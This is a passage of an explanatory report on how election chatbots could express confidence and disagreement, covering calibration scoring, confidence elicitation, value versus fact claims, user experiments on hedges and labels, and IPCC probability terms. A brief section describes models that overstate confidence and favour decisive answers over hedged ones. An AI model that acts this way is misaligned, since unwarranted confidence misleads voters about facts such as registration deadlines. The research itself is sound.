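The factual experiments used questions on which participants had little at stake and no party to defend. Voters may be less willing to follow a unanimous panel on a question that divides the parties, and they may use any disagreement to pick the answer that suits their side. Willingness to follow a unanimous panel also varied between Tsuchiya and Baba's tasks. When all three advisers gave the right answer, participants whose first answer was wrong switched 90% of the time on the income task but only 54% of the time on the reoffending task, where some felt they should not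 leave such a serious decision to an AI.

The experiments may also understate the value of disagreement, because participants had little chance to look up the answer. Lee and colleagues did not let people search for information, and Kim and colleagues let them open only the links provided. In the tasks that used hotel reviews and predictions about strangers, participants had nothing practical to consult. People who saw a disagreement did a poor job of choosing between the answers on the screen, but they mostly had no other way to resolve it.

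A voter who sees two registration deadlines can check the state's election website instead of choosing between them. The display is useful to a voter who checks, even though it raises doubt about right and wrong answers alike, but a voter who doesn't check may reject a correct date because of that doubt.

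## What a stated confidence can mean for facts and for values

A comparison display can show a voter that two registration deadlines conflict, but not how likely either is to be right. An uncertainty display gives that likelihood with a label such as "80% sure". Testers can check such numbers for deadlines against the dates that states publish. It is much less clear what the number would mean beside a recommendation to vote yes on the wage measure.

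### Scoring a stated confidence

*Calibration* is how well a chatbot's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If it labels 100 answers "80% sure" and 80 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. A single answer cannot show whether a chatbot is calibrated, because even a calibrated one gets about one in five of its "80% sure" answers wrong.

Suppose a chatbot answers ten questions about registration deadlines and gives half of its answers an 80% label and half a 40% label:

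| Label | Right | Wrong | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 1 | 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.64 = 0.80 |
| 40% | 2 | 3 | 2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.16 = 1.20 |

The labels are perfectly calibrated. The last column shows the working for the *Brier score*, which is the average of (p − y)² over all the answers, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. The squared errors add up to 2.00, so the score for the ten answers is 0.20.

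A 60% label on all ten answers would also be calibrated, since six are right. But it would score 0.24, because it would no longer help the voter see which answers to check. A 90% label on all ten would score 0.33. If a model is right 60% of the time and its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones, a 60% label on every answer gives the best expected score.

Another common measure, *expected calibration error*, groups answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. It would be zero for both the mixed labels and the uniform 60%, so it cannot show which set is more useful.

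### Where the number comes from

Designers can estimate a model's confidence from its *token probabilities*. A language model writes in short pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each possible next one. If "19" has a probability of 0.7 after "October", that is a measure of the model's confidence in the date, but a rough one, because the model can write the same date in several ways and the probability is divided among them. Companies often withhold these probabilities from outside users, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*.

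A website can ask any chatbot how sure it is, but the chatbot generates that number as text, like the rest of its answer. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but that the internal pattern behind their stated confidence is almost unrelated to this information. Adjusting the stated number to match the internal accuracy information reduced calibration error. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, which an independent election website would not have for most commercial chatbots.

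*Agreement between repeated answers* can be measured without such access. If a chatbot gives October 19 in seven of ten runs, the display shows 70%. But a more consistent model is not always more accurate. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 repeated its most common answer to science questions in 89% of runs, compared with 82% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Yet that answer was right 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 52% for GPT-4.1 mini.

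The same paper compared methods on 50 questions put to GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement correlated with correctness at 0.31, and stated confidence at 0.21. A combined score had much lower calibration error (0.13) than either agreement (0.30) or stated confidence (0.32). With so few questions, the ranking could easily change. The researchers could also extract a stated confidence for only 39 of the questions.

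### How well calibrated the models are

Most models state too much confidence, though how much depends heavily on the question. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles but mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions.

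The researchers asked models to estimate a person's age at death from their sex and current age, which varied the difficulty while keeping the task the same. The models also stated the probability that their estimate was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which can be checked against official life tables. For the one-year range, they stated 34.2% on average when the true probability was 9.6%. Across all the ranges, models marketed for their reasoning were almost perfectly calibrated on average (53.5% stated, 54.2% actual), while ordinary chat models were overconfident (66.5% stated, 52.8% actual).

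If election questions follow this pattern, a label would be least reliable where voters most need it. A chatbot might express too little confidence about a well-known state deadline and too much about the opening hours of a rural county's early-voting site.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Always stating 25% and guessing among the four options would score 0.1875 on the Brier scale. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). But five of the 15 models scored worse than the guessing baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, came last with 0.367. A designer therefore has to test the exact model behind a display. Its release date or its maker's reputation will not show whether it is calibrated.

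Strong models can be badly overconfident at the limits of their ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose unsolved mathematical conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. For the 87 conjectures in the main analysis, it estimated its chance of success at 61.7% on average but settled 10.3%. The selection probably widened the gap, because choosing conjectures with high forecasts favors forecasts that are too high. The model was also predicting whether it would find a solution, which differs from judging an answer it has already given.

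Its forecasts were still useful for ranking. About 71% of the time, a conjecture it settled had a higher forecast than one it didn't settle. Similarly, the confidence figures from a badly calibrated election chatbot might help voters decide which answers to check first. A designer with a record of the chatbot's past answers could also correct the figures. If 75% of the answers that the chatbot labels 90% prove right, the display can show 75%.

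Developers can also reduce overconfidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models were better calibrated on 16 benchmarks after training that first taught them to use a wider range of confidence levels, then rewarded them for good estimates. But none of these studies focused on election questions, so a designer would still need to score the model on deadlines, polling places and voting rules.

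### When no outcome settles the question

All these scores depend on being able to tell whether an answer was right, which can be difficult even in mathematics. Khaitan and colleagues had to drop three conjectures because the statements did not pose clear true-or-false questions. They dropped two more because missing conditions let the model solve a different problem from the one intended.

No outcome can show whether a model's stated confidence in its answer to "Should the minimum wage rise?" was wrong. The election result will show which side got more votes, but not which side was right. Later employment figures might show that a forecast of job losses was too low, but people could still disagree about whether the higher pay was worth those losses. Even if a model put 60% or 95% beside "vote yes" on every wage measure for decades, the results could not be used to check that number.

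*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that treating the majority's opinion as the right answer does not solve the problem. Suppose 60 of 100 people interpret a sentence one way and 40 another. A model that predicts this split perfectly would give the more common reading 60% confidence. A tester who counts the majority's reading as correct would mark the model right on every such sentence, so its 60% confidence would look 40 points too low.

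Baan and colleagues tested this on pairs of sentences that 100 people had judged. A hypothetical model that reproduced the human split exactly had a calibration error of 0.25. A real classifier that matched people's judgements less well had a lower error, 0.14. To get a perfect score, the hypothetical model would have had to assign 100% confidence to one answer even where people were divided.

They propose comparing the model's prediction with the full split of human opinion. One of their metrics adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares and halves the total. If a model predicts that voters will split 70 to 30 on the wage measure and they actually split 55 to 45, the distance is 0.15.

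The two approaches can produce very different results for the same labels. A standard correction for overconfidence reduced the classifier's ordinary calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from human opinion fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Even a distance of zero would show only that a model predicts opinion well, and the majority could still be wrong about how to vote.

### What "60%" could mean beside a recommendation

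A 60% label beside "vote yes" has at least four possible meanings:

| Possible meaning | How to test it |
|---|---|
| A factual claim behind the recommendation is 60% likely to be true | Compare many such claims with official data or later studies |
| 60% of a named group would vote yes | Survey the group |
| The model recommends yes in 60% of its runs | Run it again many times |
| Moral views that favour yes deserve 60% of one's belief | Check the reasoning for consistency; no outcome can settle it |

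*The probability of a factual claim* is the only one of these that allows ordinary calibration, but it covers only part of the recommendation. A voter could accept that job losses are 90% likely to be small and still vote no, perhaps because they think the state should not set wages. The factual part may also be less certain than the individual claims behind it. If a recommendation depends on three independent claims that are each 80% likely, the chance that all three are true is only 51%.

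A stated confidence can mean *the share of people who hold a view*. This share is easy to test, but the designer has to decide whose views count. For a state ballot measure, the state's voters are a natural choice. Labour economists would be a better choice for the measure's effect on jobs, but they have no special expertise in how much a small employer's costs should matter compared with a cleaner's pay. Whichever group the designer chooses, a view's popularity is a poor reason to tell someone how to vote.

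*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to represent people's views. It can present the full range of reasonable answers, which for the wage measure might include yes, no, and support for a smaller increase. It can adopt a particular perspective when asked, such as that of a small employer. Or it can give each answer as often as a particular population would, for example 55% yes, 38% no and 7% undecided. Only the third way comes with percentages, and they measure how many people hold a view, not whether the view is reasonable or factually sound.

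Their definition counts an answer as reasonable if it has either suggestive evidence or the support of a large part of the population. That works for value judgements, but for facts a display should separate evidence from popular support. Even if many people believe that same-day registration is illegal, that is not a reasonable answer in a state that allows it.

Presenting a range of views avoids a misleading percentage, but the range also needs to be tested. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests two measures. *Coverage* is the share of the views on a reference list that the model includes, and *validity* is the share of the model's views that are on the list. Both depend on who wrote the list. If a voter guide lists four positions on the wage measure and a model gives five, three of which match, the model's coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%.

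Scoring answers only on coverage can reward ones that are too long. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) notes that one coverage score always rises as a model adds perspectives, even if the answer becomes harder to read. Adding one group's view may also make another group approve of the answer less. A range of answers can also give weak positions the same prominence as strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest showing the support or certainty for each answer, which again raises the question of what the number measures.

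*The spread of a model's own answers* is the easiest to produce, but it describes the model's behaviour rather than the merits of the measure. If a developer trained a model to recommend yes every time, the label would rise to 100% without any new evidence about wages. Repeated runs may also miss positions that the model would state if asked differently. *POW* (2025) distinguishes the political position a model gives by default from the range it will express, and probes 28 models for the most extreme positions they will take. Ten ordinary runs would mostly sample the default.

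### When models and people disagree about the same things

Using several models might seem to solve this, because their disagreement could reflect real disagreement among people. Some evidence for this comes from political texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three PhD students classify texts from 14 political science studies, for example by whether a passage contained moral rhetoric or negative campaigning.

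The models disagreed more on the texts that divided the students. The researchers measured disagreement as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that said yes, so it is zero when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven studies where the students agreed more overall, it averaged 0.075 on texts where the students were unanimous and 0.250 on texts where they were not. Two dissenters among 13 models would produce about the higher figure.

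Unclear instructions caused some of the disagreement. When the researchers clarified the rules for one task, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the students, although two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

Designers could use this result to improve a display's questions. Models may disagree about whether the wage measure is "good for workers" because the phrase could refer to hourly pay, total earnings or the number of jobs. If they agree once the question is limited to hourly pay, the earlier disagreement was about wording. If they agree on pay and jobs but still disagree about how to vote, a difference in priorities is a more likely explanation.

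But the models were applying a researcher's definitions to texts, not advising voters. On a ballot measure, voters could split evenly while a panel of models that share a political lean unanimously recommended voting yes. Agreement among models is therefore not a reliable sign that people agree.

### Confidence in moral views

The remaining meaning in the table comes from philosophy. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a government that knows every effect of a carbon tax, which would make people alive today poorer and people in the future better off. The government could still be unsure what to do because it does not know how to weigh one group's interests against the other's. The book represents this uncertainty by dividing a person's belief, or *credence*, among moral theories.

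A voter could do the same with the wage measure, for example by giving 60% credence to a view that prioritizes the lowest paid and 40% to one that prioritizes avoiding job losses. The 60% has a clear meaning even though no future event will confirm it, but turning it into a vote is difficult.

One rule is to follow the view in which the voter has the most credence, which would mean voting yes. MacAskill and colleagues' default rule is to multiply how strongly each view favours an option by the voter's credence in that view, then choose the option with the highest total. If yes is better by 2 units on the view that favours the lowest paid, and no is better by 5 units on the other view, yes gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and no gets 0.4 × 5 = 2.0. Under this rule the voter should therefore vote no, despite having more credence in the view that favours yes.

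This calculation requires a common unit for the strength of reasons across moral views, which may not exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this a central problem for the approach. It adds that some theories do not assign numbers to wrongs at all, and that a theory with enormous stakes can dominate the result even when a person thinks it is very unlikely to be true. Some philosophers conclude that what a person ought to do does not depend on their moral beliefs. Others reply that people still have to decide and have only their uncertain beliefs to guide them.

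For a chatbot, the more immediate problem is whose credences to use. MacAskill and colleagues mostly leave open which credences people ought to have, so a developer cannot get the numbers from their method. If the chatbot used its own credences, voters would have no record to judge it by. Asking voters about their priorities would at least make the result depend on their values.

### Splitting the wage measure

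The carbon tax example suggests that a designer can divide up a ballot measure by asking what a voter would still have to decide after learning all its effects. Everything else is a factual claim and may deserve a confidence label if someone can later check it.

The measure's text settles the claim that the wage would rise from $12 to $17 over three years, so the display can link to the text instead of giving a percentage. The number of workers who would gain depends on whether the count includes those just above $17. Nakamura and colleagues count all ambiguous texts as "no", then all as "yes", and report the range. The same approach would give 300,000 to 450,000 workers.

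A forecast of job losses is harder to score because nobody can observe the same state both with and without the measure. The forecast has to include a method for estimating the difference, such as comparing the state with similar states that did not raise their wage. If the measure does not pass, the forecast can never be scored. Even if it passes, one measure produces only one result, so trust in a 75% label has to be based on the model's record on many earlier forecasts.

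The resulting display might look like this, with invented figures:

| Question | Answer | Confidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would the measure do? | Raise the minimum wage from $12 to $17 over three years | No score needed | Text of the measure |
| How many workers earn less than $17 now? | 270,000 to 330,000 | 90% | State wage survey |
| How many jobs would be lost by the third year? | Fewer than 20,000 | 75% | Named comparison with similar states |
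| Are the raises worth the possible job losses and the costs to small employers? | Depends on your priorities | No score | No outcome can settle it |

Below the table, the display could express the trade-off as a ratio. With 300,000 workers earning less than $17, a loss of 20,000 jobs would mean one job lost for every 15 of those workers. The display could then give the main reasons for voting each way, without a percentage. A single "60% sure: vote yes" would hide the stronger evidence about pay and the choice the voter has to make.

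### Whether facts and values can be separated

A critic could object that this table does not separate facts from values. Someone chose to forecast jobs rather than child poverty, prices or workers' bargaining power, and chose 20,000 as the threshold, which could make a loss of 19,000 seem acceptable. Even counting "jobs lost" requires deciding whether to include a worker whose hours fall by half. Nakamura and colleagues similarly argue that, in their own field, rules for classifying texts that are both usable and meaningful always leave some ambiguity.

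The objection is right that a designer's values affect which facts appear, but once the question is fixed, the answer need not depend on those values. A union organizer and a restaurant owner may disagree about whether 20,000 lost jobs would be too many and still accept the same study as the test of whether the state lost them. Because they agree on the test, the 75% has a meaning that both can check.

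A claim about a ballot measure should get a percentage only if the measure's supporters and opponents would accept the same source, named in advance, as settling it. "Fewer than 20,000 jobs lost" could pass if both sides agreed on the baseline for counting losses. "Job losses would be modest" would fail, because the two sides could accept the same figure and still disagree about whether it was modest.

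The rule does not determine which claims to display. A display with four forecasts about jobs and one about pay could sway voters towards no, even if every number were perfectly calibrated. Designers could invite the campaigns for and against the measure to nominate the same number of claims each, but this would give a weak case as much space as a strong one.

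## How people respond to expressed uncertainty

A well-calibrated confidence label helps voters only if they read, understand and act on it. Researchers have tested hedges, percentages, colours and labels on medical questions, logic puzzles, trivia and car buying. None of the experiments below used a candidate, a ballot measure or a voting rule. The closest used trivia questions in which politics was one of seven topics. Any claim about how voters would react to "60% sure" beside a registration deadline is therefore an inference from other subjects.

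### The gap between a model's confidence and its users'

Without a label, people have to judge an answer's reliability from its prose. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. They showed 301 US residents answers from three models, with an explanation of most answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Participants did not see the probability the model had assigned to its answer.

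In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's own probability was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. Participants who read ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so the explanations left out useful information that the probabilities contained. These participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

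For 179 of the participants, the researchers varied whether answers began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and whether a long explanation, a short one or none followed. Participants were more confident in answers that expressed more certainty, as one would hope. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words. ChatGPT's answers to voting-advice questions were several times longer, so their length alone may make them more convincing.

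The researchers had assigned the wording without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of accurate wording, they then analyzed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with a low probability. In those cases, participants' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

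However, matched wording did not change how accurately participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves. Most had little knowledge of their own to rely on. When they overrode the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if a person can find a better one, and these participants had no other source to consult.

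### "I'm not sure, but..."

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 US participants answered eight yes/no medical questions and could consult any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. For some participants, half of the AI's answers contained a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or in impersonal form ("It's not clear, but...").

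| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Final answer right | Wish to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| No AI answers | – | 74.2% | – |

Kim and colleagues found that first-person hedges significantly lowered users' agreement with the AI's answers and raised users' accuracy, compared with unhedged answers. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant, and they conclude that the exact wording of a hedge matters.

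Agreement and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups, so the evidence on wording is less clear than it looks. Impersonal hedges also lowered agreement more for the answers that contained them. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of plain answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, compared with 79.5% and 73.4% in the first-person group. First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, including its unhedged answers. Participants' explanations fit this reading, since 20.7% of those who saw first-person hedges attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones.

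The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue about whether an answer was wrong. Accuracy probably rose because people checked other sources. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. Sohn, Hong and Park, in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, also saw more checking after hedges. People opened the cited source 70% of the time with a hedge and 30% without one, but the study was a pilot with only six participants, so it adds little evidence.

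### Marking words, steps or whole answers

Later work suggests that showing more detail about uncertainty does not always make people more careful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a small OpenAI model, half of them wrong. A quarter of the participants saw only the answers. The others saw one of three displays:

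- *Whole answer*: a bar showing one uncertainty percentage for the entire response.
- *Reasoning steps*: a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own percentage.
- *Single words*: a red background that was darker for words to which the model had given a lower probability.

The red words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose about as much for wrong answers (51.7% to 57.3%) as for right ones (82.7% to 88.6%), so the display, which was meant to encourage doubt, made people more trusting in general. People may have taken the unmarked words as confirmed. The probability of a word is also a poor guide to whether a fact is true. In "You must register by October 19", software might mark "must" because the model could easily have written "should", but leave a wrong date unmarked.

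Participants checked outside sources less when they saw the diagram of reasoning steps. They clicked on links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% when they saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. One explained that the tool seemed "to summarize all key information". The diagram did make searching more selective, with participants searching on 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right, but accuracy did not rise.

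The bar for the whole answer had no significant effect on agreement or on how often people checked. Accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 65.7% across the four groups, with no significant differences. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the model's estimates were often overconfident, which would have made many wrong answers look reliable. The experiment can't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in how uncertainty was calculated and drawn, and only the diagram added arguments.

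### Colouring the figures that matter

Colour worked much better in an experiment where it marked the number people needed to check. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length.

In the first experiment, 90 people compared cars using either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. The AI users took about half as long and were just as accurate on four easy comparisons. On a fifth, the AI tended to report the wrong cargo space, and only 47% of its users chose the right car, compared with 93% of the search engine users.

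A second experiment split 120 people into three groups to test colouring the measurements in the AI's answers. One group saw no colours. Another saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less, and the third also saw the remaining measurements in green. On the comparison where the AI tended to be wrong, 26% of people chose correctly without colours, 53% with red only and 58% with both colours. Accuracy on the easy comparisons was similar in all three groups.

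The colours helped because they led people to ask again, mostly where the AI was likely to be wrong. Of the 31 people shown the colours who began the hard comparison with one question covering both cars, 15 asked a meaningful follow-up, compared with 5 of 24 on the easy comparison before it.

The experiment also made checking unusually effective. The model received the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the hard comparison, so asking again usually produced the right figure. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw the colours chose the wrong car. Checking may help less with an election chatbot, which might repeat the same wrong deadline when asked again.

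### When a warning also drives people away from right answers

A warning can reduce overreliance simply by making people less willing to follow any advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this with 400 people on logic problems from a law-school entrance exam and on photographs of jars, in which participants had to estimate the number of beans. People answered, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. On the logic problems, the advice was wrong half the time. Some participants saw one of three interventions:

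- a fixed disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information"
- red and pink highlights on words to which the model had given a low probability
- advice that supported an answer without stating it

On the logic problems, the highlights and the unstated answers significantly reduced overreliance. People also followed good advice less often, though that drop was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between following good and bad advice, and only on the logic problems. No intervention significantly changed people's final performance on the logic problems or the jars.

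Surprisingly, the same sentence on every answer did best, though it gave no clue about which answers were wrong. Perhaps it made people reread the problem, which can expose an error in a logic puzzle but not a wrong date in a registration deadline. Bo and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning they see all the time. Their participants saw only four pieces of advice, too few to test for this.

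Their measure of balance divides the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. A higher ratio looks better, but it can rise while people's decisions get worse. Suppose 1,000 voters each have a registration date in mind that differs from the one a chatbot gives them. The chatbot is right for 800 of them. A warning on every answer then lowers both rates by 20 percentage points:

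| | Follow the right date (of 800) | Follow the wrong date (of 200) | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 480 (60%) | 80 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Warning on every answer | 320 (40%) | 40 (20%) | 2.0 |

The warning halves overreliance and improves the ratio, but it keeps 160 voters from adopting the right date and only 40 from adopting a wrong one. If none of these voters looks the date up, at least 120 more voters end up with a wrong date. If the chatbot had been wrong half the time, the warning would have kept 100 voters from adopting wrong dates and 100 from adopting right ones.

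Several of these experiments had the AI give wrong answers half the time so that participants would see enough errors. That makes general wariness look more useful than it would be with the chatbots in the IFPG audit, which were right far more often.

In an exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues, a first-person hedge lowered participants' accuracy on medical questions from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% when the AI was wrong. If hedges on election answers had the same effects, adding one to every answer would improve accuracy only if the chatbot was wrong more than about 26% of the time. Hedging would then have helped slightly with Claude, which was wrong or out of date on a third of voting questions in the audit, and hurt slightly with ChatGPT, which was wrong on a tenth. For impersonal hedges, the threshold is about 43%. Both thresholds are uncertain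 because they come from small differences on eight questions.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes about deadlines are more serious than others. A voter who doubts the correct date and checks it loses a few minutes, while a voter who trusts a date that is too late may lose the chance to vote. That difference could justify a warning that slightly lowers accuracy, as long as it comes with an easy way to check. The argument is weaker for a warning about the effects of the wage measure, because checking those could take hours.

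### Giving reasons for doubt

Another approach is to show why an answer might be wrong. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates science and maths problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Participants had to judge whether an AI's answers, half of them wrong, were correct. There were 25 people in each group, and the paper's figures imply the following rates for three of the five groups:

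| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Of the three formats, people accepted wrong answers least often with that one, and it didn't lead them to reject more right answers, as a general warning can. But the step-by-step reasoning led to the same overall accuracy, because it helped people accept more right answers. With about 200 judgements per group, chance could easily explain the gap between 53.8% and 60.4%.

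For a factual claim about the wage measure, this format might give the strongest evidence for and against the prediction that job losses would be small. Voters could then judge the reasons instead of reacting to a general signal of doubt, though they would have more to read.

### Labels, percentages and abstention

The largest of these experiments found that the choice of label makes little difference. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer came with either no indicator or one of five: a high or low confidence label, the same information in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a confident or doubtful phrase.

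Changing the stated confidence from high to low reduced people's ratings of an answer's accuracy by only 0.15 points on a five-point scale, from 3.77 to 3.62. Participants trusted plain labels slightly more than percentages, but only before they learned whether the answer was right. The study measured opinions of a screenshot rather than decisions, so it does not show whether any of the indicators reduces overreliance.

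In interviews with eight AI users, most preferred percentages because the numbers seemed more exact, but the users disagreed about what they meant. Some thought a percentage was the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer matched its source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer. A voter who believed this and saw "85%" beside a registration deadline would take it as a reason not to check the date. A label such as "About 85 in 100 answers like this are right" would at least make clear which meaning the designer intended.

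Words need less explanation than numbers, and *U-Lens* (2026) notes that people already use language to interpret a chatbot's answers. But words are less precise, since one reader could take "I'm not sure" to mean a 30% chance that the answer is right, and another could take it to mean 60%.

Abstention, in which the chatbot declines to answer, is the strongest expression of doubt. None of these experiments tested it directly, but Kim and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of its effects because it included participants who saw no AI answers, most of whom searched the web instead. On questions the AI got wrong, these participants were right 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for those who saw the AI's unhedged answers. On questions the AI got right, they were right 77.9% of the time, compared with 88.5% for those who saw the unhedged answers.

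By those figures, withholding an answer would improve accuracy when the answer was less than about 75% likely to be right. The threshold could be higher for voting questions, because an official website usually gives a clearer answer about the date than a web search gives to a difficult medical question. A chatbot can also withhold only part of an answer, such as which way to vote on the wage measure.

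The table compares the formats, but it can't rank them, because no experiment tested them all on the same questions.

| Format | Effect in experiments | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | Less agreement, higher accuracy | Less wish to use the system |
| Impersonal hedge | Same direction, not significant overall | May lead people to reject more right answers |
| Percentage or bar | Little change in trust or accuracy | People disagree about what the number means |
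| High or low label | Small change in perceived accuracy | Hides differences within each level |
| Colour on individual words | More agreement in one study, less overreliance on one task in another | Marks unusual wording as well as doubtful facts |
| Colour on key figures | Accuracy doubled on an error-prone task | Misses errors the model is confident about |
| Same disclaimer on every answer | Better reliance on one of two tasks | Users may learn to ignore it |
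| Abstention | Not tested directly | Users must find the answer elsewhere |

### Why developers may avoid hedging

A developer may have commercial reasons to avoid first-person hedges, even though they did the most for accuracy. People who saw them rated their wish to use the system at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 among those who saw none. One complained that the AI was "very non-committal". If a company chose between two versions of a chatbot by asking users which they preferred to keep using, it could end up with the one that hedged less, even if that version's users made more mistakes. The results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest a similar incentive to produce long, assured answers, since users have more confidence in them whether or not they are right.

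Models overstate their confidence and tend to hedge little. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research in which models favoured decisive answers over hedged ones. A company that wanted its chatbot to express more doubt would have to work against this tendency, though the finding does not show that companies deliberately suppress hedging.

Expressing uncertainty does not always put users off. Impersonal hedges did not make people less willing to use the system (3.36). In the car experiment, people rated their experience 4.2 out of 5 without colours, 3.9 with red only and 3.7 with both colours, but the differences were not statistically significant. A company worried about losing users could start with impersonal hedges or colours, though the hedges also had less effect on accuracy.

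Confident mistakes can also reduce trust in a company. After Warren and colleagues revealed whether the chatbot's answer was right, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points on a five-point scale among people who had seen a high-confidence indicator, and 0.41 among those who had seen a low-confidence one. But users lose this trust only when they discover the mistake. A voter who misses a registration deadline because of a wrong answer will probably find out, but one who believes a wrong estimate of job losses from the wage measure may never know.

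## Probability words in climate assessments and how partisans read them

When a chatbot writes that job losses would "likely" be small, voters cannot tell whether it means 55% or 95%. Climate scientists faced this problem before chatbots existed and tried to solve it by giving each probability word an official range. Researchers have since tested how thousands of people read those words. These studies are closer to election questions than experiments on medicine or trivia are, because climate change divides people politically.

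### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two United Nations bodies set up, assesses climate research for governments and the public. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out two scales for its authors. *Likelihood* is the probability that something has happened or will happen:

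| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an author who writes "likely" has not ruled out near certainty. Authors who know enough to give a narrower range, such as 90–95%, should give that instead.

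*Confidence* describes how well founded a finding is, on five levels from very low to very high. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. More evidence and more agreement generally mean more confidence, but no formula converts the two ratings into a confidence level, and the levels have no percentages attached.

The IPCC needs both scales because two people can give the same probability with different levels of confidence. Someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can say with very high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%. Someone who knows nothing about the coin might also say 50%, but only to admit ignorance. The guidance forbids using "about as likely as not" in this second way. Authors who lack knowledge should instead describe the evidence, for example as "limited evidence, low agreement".

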